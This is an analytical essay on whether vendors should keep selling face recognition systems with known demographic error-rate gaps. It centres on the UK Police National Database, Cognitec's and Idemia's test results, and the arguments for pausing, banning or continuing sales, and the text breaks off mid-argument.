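# Should vendors keep selling AI systems they know to be biased? Government buyers, responsibility and outside pressure

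## Known error-rate gaps and the example of the UK Police National Database

Police forces, courts and welfare agencies buy software that makes judgements about people or suggests them to officials. Face recognition software proposes an identity for a face in a photograph. Risk-scoring software estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another offence, and predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen or who will be involved. All of these systems make mistakes, and some make a particular kind of mistake more often about one group than another, a difference called an error-rate gap when it has been measured. The gap is known once a named party has measured it or learned of it from someone who has. The seller then has to decide whether to keep selling the system, change it, restrict who may have it, or take it off the market.

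Deciding whether to keep selling a biased face search system is harder than it would be for most faulty goods, because the people harmed by its errors are not party to the contract. If the brakes on a police van fail, the force that bought it finds out quickly and wants its money back. If a face search returns the wrong woman, the force loses some officers' time, but she may face questioning or arrest. She did not choose the software, cannot switch to a competitor's, and may never learn that a search returned her picture. The seller and buyer can therefore both be satisfied with a system that works badly for her. Ending the sale would also harm people outside the contract, since the same searches identify violent offenders and missing people. The victims and families who benefit also have no say in the purchase.

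The UK Police National Database shows who the parties are in practice. It has pooled the intelligence records of local forces since 2011, and the Home Office (the British interior ministry) added face search in 2013. The Home Office is the buyer. The users are all 43 police forces in England and Wales, the Scottish and Northern Irish police, the National Crime Agency and several other bodies. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), they run about 25,000 face searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs. The vendor is Cognitec, a German company that also built the face-search system. Some vendors resell a model that a separate developer made, but the Home Office mentions no reseller here. The searches also affect two people outside these organisations: the person searched for, whose face appears in footage from a crime, and the person wrongly matched, who is in the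 database because police once photographed her at a station.

### How often the software is wrong, and about whom

The police use the software for one-to-many search, which compares one face with every face in a database. (A passport gate does an easier one-to-one comparison, checking a traveller against the single identity she claims.) An officer uploads a picture, called the probe, and the software scores each stored photograph for similarity to it and lists the closest. The police can also set a threshold, a score that a photograph must exceed for the software to report it as a possible match. Raising the threshold reduces false matches, because fewer strangers resemble the probe closely enough to exceed it. It also loses some true matches, because an old or blurred photograph of the right person may score too low.

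The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (October 2025) gives two rates for Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5, the version of the software the police use. The true positive identification rate is the share of searches for people in the database that return the right person. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that still return somebody above the threshold. The Home Office commissioned the test, but the Laboratory is Britain's national measurement institute and neither sells nor uses the software, so the test was independent.

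The Laboratory used pictures of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, including 98 Asian, 111 Black and 168 white people. The pictures included custody-style portraits, phone and camera photographs taken indoors and outdoors, and selfies. The testers added one portrait of each volunteer to a database of about 180,000 real custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police, with about 30,000 each of Asian women, Asian men, Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They then ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's portrait in the database and 3,914 with it left out.

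With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But without a threshold, every search for someone who is not in the database returns a list of other people, so the useful figures are those at particular thresholds. The table uses the Laboratory's false positive rates to show how many of every 1,000 searches for people not in the database produce a false match.

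| Threshold | True positive rate, everyone | False matches per 1,000 searches: everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 326 | 116 | 437 | 510 | 716 | 268 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 131 | 24 | 186 | 237 | 385 | 62 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 27 | 0.4 | 40 | 55 | 99 | 4 |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

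At a threshold of 0.80, which the Laboratory chose for its analysis of false positives, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Women accounted for almost all of the false matches among Black subjects, with a rate of 9.9% compared with 0.4% for Black men. The rate was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those aged 42 and over (0.1%).

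The gap is almost certainly real, since differences this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand such tests, but its exact size is uncertain. The Laboratory's standard error for the white rate is as big as the rate itself, probably because only one search went wrong. For the 60 Black women, the standard error implies a true figure between roughly 50 and 150 false matches per 1,000. A ratio such as "a hundred times more often than white women" therefore has a very small denominator, and a slightly different set of volunteers could have halved or doubled it.

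At a threshold of 0.90 the false matches disappeared, but the software found only 91.9% of the people who were in the database: 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people, with Black men lowest at 83%. A missed match does no direct harm to the person searched for, but it does harm the investigation and the victim. The choice of threshold therefore affects who is harmed by errors as well as how many errors there are. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 lowered the true match rate by 1.6 percentage points and removed more than nine in ten of the false matches. At 0.85 the remaining differences in false positives were too small for the National Physical Laboratory to call statistically significant. On these photographs, at least, a buyer could have used 0.85 and had most of the software's benefit with little of the gap between groups.

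Who is wrongly listed as a candidate also depends on whom the police search for, because a false match usually belongs to the same group as the person searched for. At a threshold of 0.70, with equal numbers of searches for each group, the Laboratory found that Black women made up 37% of the false candidates that ranked first and white men 4%. When it reweighted the searches to follow national arrest numbers, Black women's share fell to 9% and white men's rose to 29%. It concluded that the make-up of the searches can affect the outcome more than the algorithm's own bias does. That is true of the totals, but Black women would still be overrepresented relative to their share of arrests. They were about 1% of the people arrested and would be 9% of the false candidates, while white men were about 69% of those arrested and would be 29% of the false candidates.

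Most of the differences between live use and the test would probably increase errors. The volunteers' photographs were sharp and well framed, whereas police probes often come from CCTV. The live database is also about a hundred times larger than the test one, so each search includes many more strangers who might look like the probe. Trained officers may catch some errors when they check the candidates before anyone acts on them, but the Laboratory did not test the effect of these checks.

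### What the Home Office and police chiefs knew

The Laboratory's report became public on 4 December 2025, but the buyer and the users had known of the gap for much longer. Wilding and Boffey reconstructed the history from police documents in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a joint investigation by Liberty Investigates and the Guardian. Versions of the face search from before 2021 performed worse and had similar problems. The Home Office upgraded the algorithm in 2021, and its tests the following year found seven times as many correct matches as before. They also found more false positives for women than for men, and performance that varied between racial groups. The Home Office therefore knew of the gap from 2022. It commissioned the Laboratory's independent testing in winter 2023, while it was working to increase the number of face searches considerably.

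Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the system returned more incorrect matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. According to its own documents, the change "significantly reduces the impact of bias" across race, age and sex. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, and forces complained that a once effective tactic now gave results "of limited benefit". The Council reversed its decision the month after making it.

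This is about the clearest case of a known gap on the public record. The police applied a remedy that required no new software or vendor action, then withdrew it because it reduced their leads. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. The forces' case depends on how valuable the lost leads were, which the fall from 56% to 14% does not measure.

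A search can return a possible match for two reasons: the person is in the database and the software finds him, or the person is absent and the software reports a stranger. If *m* is the share of searches for people who are in the database, then, leaving aside the occasional search that finds only a stranger although the right person is there,

share of searches with a possible match = *m* × true positive rate + (1 − *m*) × false positive rate.

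The police published neither *m* nor either of the rates in live use, so the two percentages could reflect very different outcomes. Suppose that 14% of searches were for people in the database, that the software found all of them at both thresholds, and that the higher threshold eliminated false matches. Then every match lost by raising the threshold was false, and at the old setting nearly half of all searches for people not in the database had returned a false match. Suppose instead that 56% of searches were for people in the database and that neither threshold produced false matches. Then the higher threshold discarded three-quarters of the true matches.

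The Laboratory's test rates do not explain the fall in the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%. If the police had raised the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 and the software had performed as it did in the test, the share would have fallen to about 51%. A move from 0.70 to 0.90 would have brought it down to about 32%. Something in live use must have been quite different. The old threshold may have been lower than 0.70, or the far larger database may have produced many more false matches at the same threshold. In both cases, most of the lost leads pointed to the wrong people. Alternatively, poor photographs may have pushed the scores of true matches below the new threshold, in which case the forces were right that they had lost real suspects. Checking how many of a sample of the lost leads had led to the right person would have settled the question, but the figures in the published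 account include no such count.

The threshold the police went back to is not public either, and the Home Office and the Council both refused to disclose it to Wilding and Boffey. The Home Office's *Summary* provides a clue, since it gives a true positive rate of over 99% at the setting the police use. In the Laboratory's test, the software reached that level only at a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the gap in false matches is large. The Home Office said the problem arose "in a limited set of circumstances", but if its own figure is right, those circumstances probably included ordinary use.

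### The regulator, the reply and the new algorithm

The day after publication, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, complained that nobody had told it about the bias. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney wrote that the office had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police, and that it was asking the Home Office for urgent clarity. Police chiefs had by then known for more than a year. This matters for the wider question because people who are wrongly matched cannot bargain with the vendor or the buyer, and a regulator, one of the few bodies that can press their interests, cannot do so if it doesn't know about the test results.

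The Home Office replied that trained officers check every result and look for other evidence before acting, so no decision rests on the software alone. It said it had asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the system, and had bought a new algorithm that, at suitable settings, has no significant variation between groups. It also pointed to the public sector equality duty, which legally requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect protected groups.

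The inspectorate reported in November 2026, and its findings weaken the first answer. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which follows the Guardian's coverage, reports that some investigators did not know that a face match was intelligence to follow up rather than evidence. Some acted without enough further enquiry, and in a small number of cases officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, which exposed some people to a false match when they should not have been in the database. According to police documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrest from these searches up to November 2025. That is somewhat reassuring, but nobody knows how many people police questioned after a false match. CaraComp's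 *Facial recognition technology* (2026) notes that the inspectors also found that forces do not always log their searches, which makes it hard to trace a mistaken arrest to an unrecorded search.

The new algorithm, intended for a new national face matching service, is MBSS FR, from the French company Idemia. According to the Home Office's second *Summary* (2025), published on the same day as the first, the ministry chose it in an open competition, partly on how well each bidder's algorithm performed in the Home Office's own test environment. The National Physical Laboratory tested it with the same volunteers and method as before. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that at any threshold between 3052 and 3981 (Idemia's scores run on a different scale from Cognitec's), the software found every person who was in the database and returned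 no matches for those who were not.

Gaps appeared only when the Laboratory set the threshold well outside that range. At a low setting that let false positives rise to 5% overall, the only significant difference was by age. At a high setting that cut true positives to 95% overall, the software found 92.5% of Black people, 95.2% of white people and 97.4% of Asian people. Among Black women, it found 90.2%. The software's perfect score came from a test with clear photographs and a database of 180,000, so we don't know how wide the safe range will be with CCTV stills and millions of custody pictures. The comparison with Cognitec is still fair because both algorithms were given the same task, and it shows that by 2025 a buyer did not have to accept the gap in order to find suspects.

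The Home Office presented the purchase as a response to the Laboratory's findings, but the dates make that only partly convincing. It put the new service out to tender in July 2024, two months before police chiefs heard about the gap. Biometric Update's *UK publishes tender for police facial recognition* links the tender to a minister's promise to expand police face recognition and to plans he announced in October 2023 for a national system. The Home Office knew its own 2022 results when it wrote the tender, and performance by group may have influenced its choice among the bidders. But the replacement looks like part of an expansion that would have happened anyway.

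It is unclear whether Idemia's algorithm was in use by late 2026, but the available evidence suggests it was not. In December 2025 the Home Office planned an operational test for early 2026 and expected the algorithm to enter service that year. But the inspectors' report of November 2026 described an algorithm that was still more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly. That fits Cognitec's software and would be surprising for Idemia's at the recommended settings, although the inspectors may have been describing the months before a switch. According to CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, the inspection also found that UK police ran 291,341 searches of stored images in the year to March 2026, and that 74% returned at least one possible match. If the inspectors counted in the same way as the police chiefs had, that share is up from 56% in 2024 and far above the 14%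 that the stricter threshold produced. The number of searches also rose, from 252,798 in 2024, according to POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office.

On 4 November 2026, a week before the inspectors' findings appeared, the government announced that it would legislate for police use of face recognition and create an independent oversight body with powers to enforce standards (Home Office, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, 2026). Until Parliament passes such a law, the Home Office and the police will continue to choose the algorithm and threshold.

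### What Cognitec knew

There is much less evidence about what the vendor knew than about what the buyer and users knew. The main source is Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, for which Cognitec's marketing manager, Elke Oberg, answered questions by email. She wrote that several upgrades since version 5.5 had improved accuracy and significantly reduced bias. Cognitec released version 5.5 in 2020 and was selling version 5.9 by the time the Laboratory's results came out. Version 5.9 has a later matching algorithm, and between the two versions the company completely replaced the component that locates a face in the picture.

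Cognitec has also submitted algorithms for years to the US government's public face recognition tests, which report errors by group. The false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most errors, fell from 1.9% with a 2018 algorithm to 0.5% with one submitted in 2024. These percentages are not comparable with those in the table above because the Laboratory used a different test. Cognitec could see from these public results that its products made more false matches for some groups, and it went on to reduce the problem.

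So it is reasonable to say that Cognitec knew its algorithms of that generation had an error-rate gap. It is not established that the company knew of the Home Office's 2022 tests, of the Laboratory's findings before December 2025, or of the threshold that police chiefs raised and then lowered. In the published remarks, Oberg does not say whether Cognitec warned the Home Office about version 5.5 or offered it an upgrade, or whether the Home Office turned one down. These unknowns make a large difference to how one judges the company, because a vendor that urged its customer to upgrade and was refused is in a different position from one that collected its fees and said nothing.

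An improved version did exist while the UK police went on searching with the old one. The same thing had happened with another Cognitec customer, the police in New South Wales, Australia, who licensed its software in 2011 and bought no updates. Information Age's *NSW Police switch off Cognitec facial recognition* reports that the force stopped using it in 2025, shortly after public criticism of its bias and an audit that warned of the risks, but would not give its reason. In both countries, if Cognitec had stopped selling the old version to new customers, that would not have helped the people in the existing buyer's database. Only an upgrade, a stricter threshold or an end to the licence could have helped them. Biometric Update suggested that vendors or regulators might start to write time limits into contracts for such software.

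## The case for stopping sales

Some critics want vendors to pause sales of a system with a known gap until the vendor has closed the gap and an independent test has confirmed it. Others want a ban that would keep some systems from police and border agencies however well they work. Both groups would have objected to Cognitec selling its 2020 software, but they would disagree about Idemia's replacement, which showed no gap at suitable settings in the National Physical Laboratory's test.

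### A pause until the gap is closed

One of the best-known calls for a pause came in 2020, when the US policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest computing society, urged an immediate halt to virtually all government use of face recognition. James Hendler, then the committee's chairman, gave the reasons in The Next Web's *Federal agencies are rapidly increasing their use of facial recognition* (2021). He wrote that a phone that fails to recognise its owner does no real harm, but an error that exposes someone to arrest can have drastic consequences, and the algorithms perform differently for different ethnic groups. Fingerprint and DNA matching had to pass formal evaluation before police could rely on them. Hendler wanted the halt to last until face recognition met similar standards, and until researchers and regulators understood how the conditions of use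 affect its accuracy. infoDOCKET's *A New ACM TechBrief Spotlights Privacy Ethics Problems with Facial Recognition Technology* (2022) reports that an ACM briefing that year found bias in these systems both pervasive and profound.

The committee's appeal was about use, but the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and nearly 70 other civil rights organisations had already asked Amazon to stop selling face recognition to government, as the law professor Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger recount in *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression*.

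The argument for placing the duty on the vendor is that the vendor knows the most about the fault, can repair it most cheaply, profits from the sale, and imposes the risk on people who never agreed to it. Anyone in that position should remove the danger or stop creating it.

The premise about knowledge is only partly true in the UK case. Cognitec knew how its algorithms had performed in public tests, but the Home Office knew about the photographs, the database and the threshold. A vendor usually knows most about the algorithm, while the buyer is better placed to know how its use affects people.

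The premise about repair is stronger. A vendor can correct an algorithm once and send the correction to every customer, whereas a buyer can only raise the match threshold and lose some true matches. But that loss can be small, as it was when the threshold for Cognitec's software rose from 0.80 to 0.85 in the Laboratory's test, and a buyer can change the threshold in an afternoon.

It seems fair that a vendor who profits from putting others at risk should pay to reduce that risk. The profit is also a reason to distrust the vendor's own verdict that a gap is closed, so supporters of a pause want an independent test. Essex Police paused its live face recognition in March 2026 over accuracy and bias risks, after the cameras had scanned 2.5 million people. Big Brother Watch (2026), a British civil liberties group, complained that the force appeared to have taken the company's claims "at face value"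 and deployed a system it had not tested. The headline of a 2024 article listed in the ACLU's *News & Commentary about Face Recognition Technology* is a call for communities to reject surveillance products whose makers won't allow independent evaluation.

The main argument for stopping sales is that the people these systems are used on have not consented. INCLO's *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes* describes the case of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma resident who had never been to Maryland. A bank investigator there ran security footage of a fraud through a face recognition system, which returned her name. Maryland police obtained warrants without checking whether she could have been in the state, and she spent six months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges. She had no dealings with the vendor, the bank's investigator or the police force. Selinger and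 Hartzog (2019) argue in *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance* that even if people like her were asked, their consent would mean little, because the risks are too opaque for anyone to weigh.

Few cases like hers are known. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026, mostly of Black people. A month later, the ACLU counted more than a dozen. Both totals leave out cases that never became public.

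Some of those arrests would probably have happened even with a repaired algorithm. Police arrested Christopher Gatlin without corroborating evidence after software matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face, and he spent 17 months in jail. No vendor can make a match from such a picture reliable. Passing an independent test on clear portraits would therefore be a poor reason to end a pause, and Hendler's condition about understanding the circumstances of use matters as much as his condition about standards.

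### Refusing to sell an accurate system

Supporters of a ban object to facial recognition even when it works. In *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement from Using Facial Recognition Technology*, Selinger and Hartzog (2020) accept that errors affect women and people of color most, but argue that a perfectly accurate system might be more dangerous, because those in power would find it irresistible and use it more often. People who expect the police to identify them at a protest or a place of worship may stay away. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in January 2020 and held for almost 30 hours, later said he would not want his daughters' faces in a government database even if the technology became accurate.

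Selinger and Hartzog reject the objection that this argument would also justify banning fingerprinting, which nobody proposes even though it too helps police identify people. Taking a fingerprint requires contact, they say, while a camera can collect faces from a distance, in bulk and without anyone noticing. They add that the FBI could search about 640 million photographs, compared with 145 million fingerprint records. In *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, Hartzog connects these arguments through the idea of obscurity, the protection people have because strangers cannot easily find out who they are. He argues that face recognition removes this protection, that people get used to losing it through familiar, harmless uses, and that the law does little to defend it.

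That reply is strongest against live face recognition, in which cameras compare everyone who walks past with a list of wanted people. It is weaker against a search that starts from a picture of one suspect, which is closer to how police use a fingerprint from a crime scene.

Luke Stark, then a researcher at Microsoft, objected to facial recognition itself. In *Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI*, Stark (2019) argued that these systems turn faces into numbers to compare and rank them, and that racial classification has worked this way for centuries. In his view, even a technically perfect system would be "irredeemably discriminatory". He compared the technology to plutonium, which has a few tightly controlled uses, and wanted it banned for almost all practical purposes, with possible exceptions such as aids for people with impaired sight. His argument is the hardest of these to accept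 as it stands. Software that decides whether two pictures show the same person need not sort anyone by race, and Stark's evidence that measuring faces inclines a society towards racism is mostly historical and theoretical. He also argued that the benefits are small because other methods work as well. That is plausible for logging in to a website, but less so when a face on CCTV is the only lead.

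Nabil Hassein, a programmer who advocates abolishing police and prisons, sympathised with efforts to rid software of bias but saw no reason to help the state recognise and watch members of his community (*Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, 2017). Baltimore police had used face recognition to identify people who took part in the uprising after Freddie Gray's death in custody. Hassein thought that Black people might even gain some temporary advantage from software that recognises their faces poorly. The Daily Beast opinion piece *Bots Are Terrible at Recognizing Black Faces. Let's Keep it That Way* makes the same argument.

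Whether leaving a fault alone protects anyone depends on which mistake the software makes. Hassein was writing about programs that failed to detect Black faces at all, and that failure does hide people. Cognitec's missed matches at a threshold of 0.90 would likewise have given a guilty Black man a somewhat better chance of escaping. But its false matches at 0.80 exposed Black women to suspicion for things other people had done, and leaving that fault alone would protect nobody. Hassein also proposed forbidding the police to use such unreliable systems, which would avoid this problem.

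Fixing a biased system can also burden the people it is meant to help, because vendors often do it by collecting more pictures of the group their software performs poorly on. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, describes an effort that gave Black homeless people in Los Angeles and Atlanta five-dollar Starbucks gift cards in exchange for face scans. After reports that Google was gathering images of people with dark skin, the activist Malkia Cyril said that improving accuracy should not be the goal for such an invasive system (quoted in MediaJustice, *Google reportedly targeted people with dark skin to improve facial recognition*).

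Campaign groups still hold this view, though they differ over how much to ban. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, wants to end police use of face recognition altogether. Guariglia (2025) writes in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* that the technology is too dangerous for police "whether it is fully accurate or not". In August 2026 the EFF, Big Brother Watch and six other groups asked Nottinghamshire Police to halt its planned live face recognition cameras. Collings (2026) writes in *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police* that the cameras treat everyone as a suspect by default.

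Big Brother Watch would let police keep some uses of face recognition. Its February 2026 submission to the Home Office asked for a complete ban on live face recognition or, failing that, the European Union's limits, which allow police to use it against suspects only for listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years. The group would allow searches of stored images when the person pictured is suspected of burglary or a sexual, violent or terrorist offence. A vendor that followed this advice could keep selling software for the Police National Database if the law limited searches to those crimes.

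The same dispute has reached US immigration enforcement. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026), in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, describe how federal agents in Minnesota used a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to scan the faces of people they met and search government databases. They object that the technology works less well on darker skin and that Black migrants encounter it more often. The privacy organisation EPIC (2026) has endorsed a Senate bill that would bar immigration officers from acquiring or using face recognition.

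### Whether repair reduces the harm

Supporters of a pause think the vendor's duty ends when the gap closes, while supporters of a ban think a repair removes the objection most likely to stop a sale. Some evidence supports the second view. The Security Industry Association, which represents vendors, responds to calls for restrictions by disputing the claim of inaccuracy on which it says many of them rest (*What Science Really Says About Facial Recognition Accuracy and Bias Concerns*, 2021, updated July 2026). In Virginia, lawmakers proposed replacing a year-old ban on police use with rules that included a minimum accuracy of 98% in government tests, according to Biometric Update's *The tide on face biometric bans is turning and keeps turning*. The Home Office answered the Laboratory's findings by pointing to a better algorithm. These examples show that vendors and governments treat accuracy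 as an answer to critics, but they don't prove that repairs caused extra sales.

Whether more sales would mean more harm depends on what counts as harm. If only errors count, then for any group

false matches = searches for people not in the database × false positive rate.

A repair lowers the rate of false matches, but wider use could offset this by raising the number of searches. If a repair cut the rate by 90%, roughly what the stricter threshold of 0.85 achieved for Cognitec's software, police would have to run ten times as many searches to produce as many false matches as before. Recorded searches of stored images in the UK grew by about 15% between 2024 and the year to March 2026. Considering only the number of errors, a large repair is therefore very likely to leave people better off.

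The case for a ban therefore has to rest on the harm done by correct identification. Supporters have better evidence for this harm, because equal accuracy does not produce equal exposure. Big Brother Watch found that when South Wales Police used the technology on people they had stopped or met, they were almost four times as likely to scan the faces of non-white people as of white people. Even if the software's error rate were the same for everyone, non-white residents would still face almost four times as many mistakes per head, and almost four times as many correct identifications. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in software, also accepts the point about accuracy and warns that the risks of face surveillance to civil liberties grow as the technology improves.

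Campaigners often press both objections. When Essex paused its cameras, Big Brother Watch said that live face recognition had no place in a democracy, and that if the police did use it, the public could at least expect it not to discriminate by race. This is sensible for a group that may not get its ban, because people whom the software mistakes for someone else need protection in the meantime. The drawback is that a force that paused over bias can start again with better software.

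### When the buyer knows about the gap

A vendor might say that it has told the buyer everything, and that a police force can decide for itself what to buy. According to Biometric Update's *ACM public briefing emphasizes facial recognition risks, SIA argues for responsible policy*, the Security Industry Association made a version of this argument to the leaders of Congress, saying that organisations can use the US government's published test results to avoid biased algorithms.

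Disclosure addresses only the premise about knowledge. The vendor still profits and can still repair the fault, and the buyer cannot consent on behalf of a woman the system wrongly matches. Informed buyers don't reliably protect her either, as British police chiefs showed when they returned to the looser threshold. Hartzog argued in *Amazon Needs to Stop Providing Facial Recognition Tech for the Government* that consent rules, procedures and standard contract terms were too weak to overcome the incentives to exploit such a system.

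The vendor can answer part of this argument by pointing out that public authorities impose risks on people without asking each of them, as when police arrest someone on an eyewitness's word, and that citizens accept this because legislators, courts and regulators can object. Disclosure should therefore weaken the vendor's duty when these institutions learn of the bias, since they can speak for the people at risk. It should weaken that duty much less when only the buyer and users know, as was long the case in Britain.

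Supporters of a ban do not think disclosure solves the problem, because a police force can fully understand an accurate system and still use it for the surveillance they fear.

### Systems already installed

A vendor that stops new sales must also decide what to do about its existing customers. Ending support may be worse than continuing it, because software installed on a police force's own computers can keep running without corrections, as Cognitec's did in New South Wales.

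The reasons for pausing sales support a different duty once a system has been sold. A vendor that still collects fees and can send a correction has the same control and the same profit as at the time of sale. It should offer the repaired version, help the buyer set a safer threshold until the repair is installed, and decline to renew the licence if the buyer refuses both. Giving notice would let detectives finish searches in active cases. A buyer with a permanent licence could ignore all of this, and the vendor could then do little beyond making the refusal public.

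That limit helps explain why so many critics address the user as well as the seller. The ACM committee's statement, as Selinger and Hartzog quote it, covered "current and future" use, and the Senate bill on immigration officers would forbid both acquisition and use.

### How small a gap is small enough

People who call for a pause rarely specify a numerical standard for resuming sales. Hendler asked for standards but didn't propose one. When Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling to police in 2020, Amazon set its pause at one year and Microsoft said it would wait for a national law.

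Whether a bias seems serious enough to stop sales can depend on how it is measured. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* reports that in US government tests of one-to-one comparison, the false positive rate for the worst-served group is often more than 100 times the rate for the best-served, while the absolute differences are often below 1%. Such a small difference may be tolerable at a passport gate, but it can grow in a one-to-many search. If *p* is the chance that one comparison produces a false match, and the comparisons are independent, a search of *N* photographs returns at least one false match with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* were one in a million for one group and one in a hundred million for another, about 16% of searches of a 180,000-photograph database would return a false match for people in the first group, against about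 0.2% for people in the second.

The 98% accuracy floor proposed in Virginia could miss such a gap. If it measured the share of true matches found, Cognitec's software would have passed in the Laboratory's test at a threshold of 0.80, despite its large gap in false matches. A test of statistical significance may also miss a gap that matters if the trial is small. At a threshold of 0.85, the false-match rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white people, but the Laboratory could not call the difference significant.

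A better rule would set, before the test, a maximum number of false matches a year for each group under the buyer's own conditions. As a rough illustration, suppose that Black women account for about 1% of the 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, the same as their share of arrests, and that none of the women searched for is in the database. The Laboratory's rates then give about 290 false matches a year at 0.80 and about 35 at 0.85, and the much larger live database would probably raise both figures. A competitor's algorithm produced no false matches in the same test, which makes 35 a year harder to defend than it would be if nothing better existed. A vendor that wants to resume sales should therefore have to match the best system available.

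## The case for continuing to sell

Most people who want sales to continue accept that some face recognition systems make more mistakes about some groups than others, but they think a careful vendor can contain the problem. When campaigners called for police to give up the technology, Don Erickson, chief executive of the Security Industry Association, "respectfully but firmly" disagreed. According to Security Today's *SIA issues policy on ethical use of facial recognition* (2020), he said it offers tremendous benefits when people use it responsibly and with safeguards. Other defenders of sales say that elected governments should decide what the police may use, and that a company that refuses to sell makes a political decision nobody asked it to make.

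### Disclosing the gap and containing it

The Security Industry Association's *SIA Principles for the Responsible and Effective Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2020) describes what careful selling would involve. The association wants developers and users to limit the effects of uneven performance through software design, product choice, settings and operating procedures. It says sellers should give buyers ongoing training in how to get accurate and unbiased results. It also says police should set thresholds to suit each use, have a person review the results, and never arrest anyone on a match alone.

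Police chiefs and ministers have expressed the same confidence. The Major Cities Chiefs Association (2021), which represents big-city American police forces, wrote that good policy and management could sufficiently reduce or eliminate concerns about bias, and that following best practice would have prevented the documented misuses. In December 2025 Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, told Parliament that his department knew of the risk of bias and supported the police in managing it (Parallel Parliament, *Biometrics*, 2025).

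The Security Industry Association also says that public bodies should buy only systems that perform well across demographic groups in independent tests, such as those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. Cognitec's version 5.5 at a threshold of 0.80 would be hard to defend under that standard. But the standard applies only to buyers, so a vendor could do everything the association asks of sellers and still offer a product that no government should buy under that standard.

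Amazon's dealings with American police show how little a recommended setting may achieve. It sold a face recognition service, Rekognition, whose "confidence threshold" is a similarity threshold expressed as a percentage. In July 2018 Amazon wrote that the default of 80% suited general uses but recommended 99% where accuracy was important, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*. The only police customer Gizmodo could name at the time was the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon. Business Insider reported that an officer there said "we do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold".

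The ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test* points out that Amazon and the sheriff's office published instructions together in 2017 that set the threshold at 85%. *About-Face*, from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an American watchdog, adds that Amazon privately encouraged police to use lower thresholds for investigations. Amazon had also worked with the sheriff's office on a system that listed the closest faces however low they scored, so the sheriff was not simply ignoring good advice. Amazon's defence was that police use the results to narrow the field for a human reviewer. That is partly reasonable, since a strict threshold misses some true matches. But the reviewer is then the only protection, and the vendor can no longer point to its recommended threshold as a safeguard.

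Disclosure also fails if the buyer cannot interpret what the vendor discloses. Each system scores matches on its own scale, and a detective cannot tell from a threshold on that scale how many strangers in his own force's database will score above it. Microsoft's *Facial recognition*, published in December 2018, conceded that market forces work well only if customers are well informed and able to test for accuracy and bias. Few buyers are better equipped for this than the Home Office, which ran its own tests and then commissioned a national laboratory. British police chiefs still went back to the looser threshold. The Home Office says it reissued training after the laboratory's report, but inspectors still found investigators who misunderstood what a match was.

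A vendor can reply that it could enforce the threshold instead of recommending it. Its defence would then no longer depend on the buyer's good will. Microsoft's *Facial recognition technology* (2018) observed that a company can control a complete service more easily than components that customers build into their own systems. A vendor that runs the searches on its own computers can reject any search below the agreed threshold, while one whose software runs on police computers may have to wait until the buyer installs a new version.

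### What would happen without the sale

The other arguments for selling compare the biased system with what the police would do without it. The Security Industry Association says that the police would compare faces by eye, which is slower, less accurate and potentially more biased. It cites NIST's finding that people working with face recognition do better than people working alone. It also cites the Innocence Project, which found that mistaken eyewitnesses were the key factor in 71% of overturned wrongful convictions in the United States.

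The comparison with human judgement leaves out how many more faces the software examines. Before anyone reviews the results,

expected false matches = strangers compared × chance of a false match per comparison.

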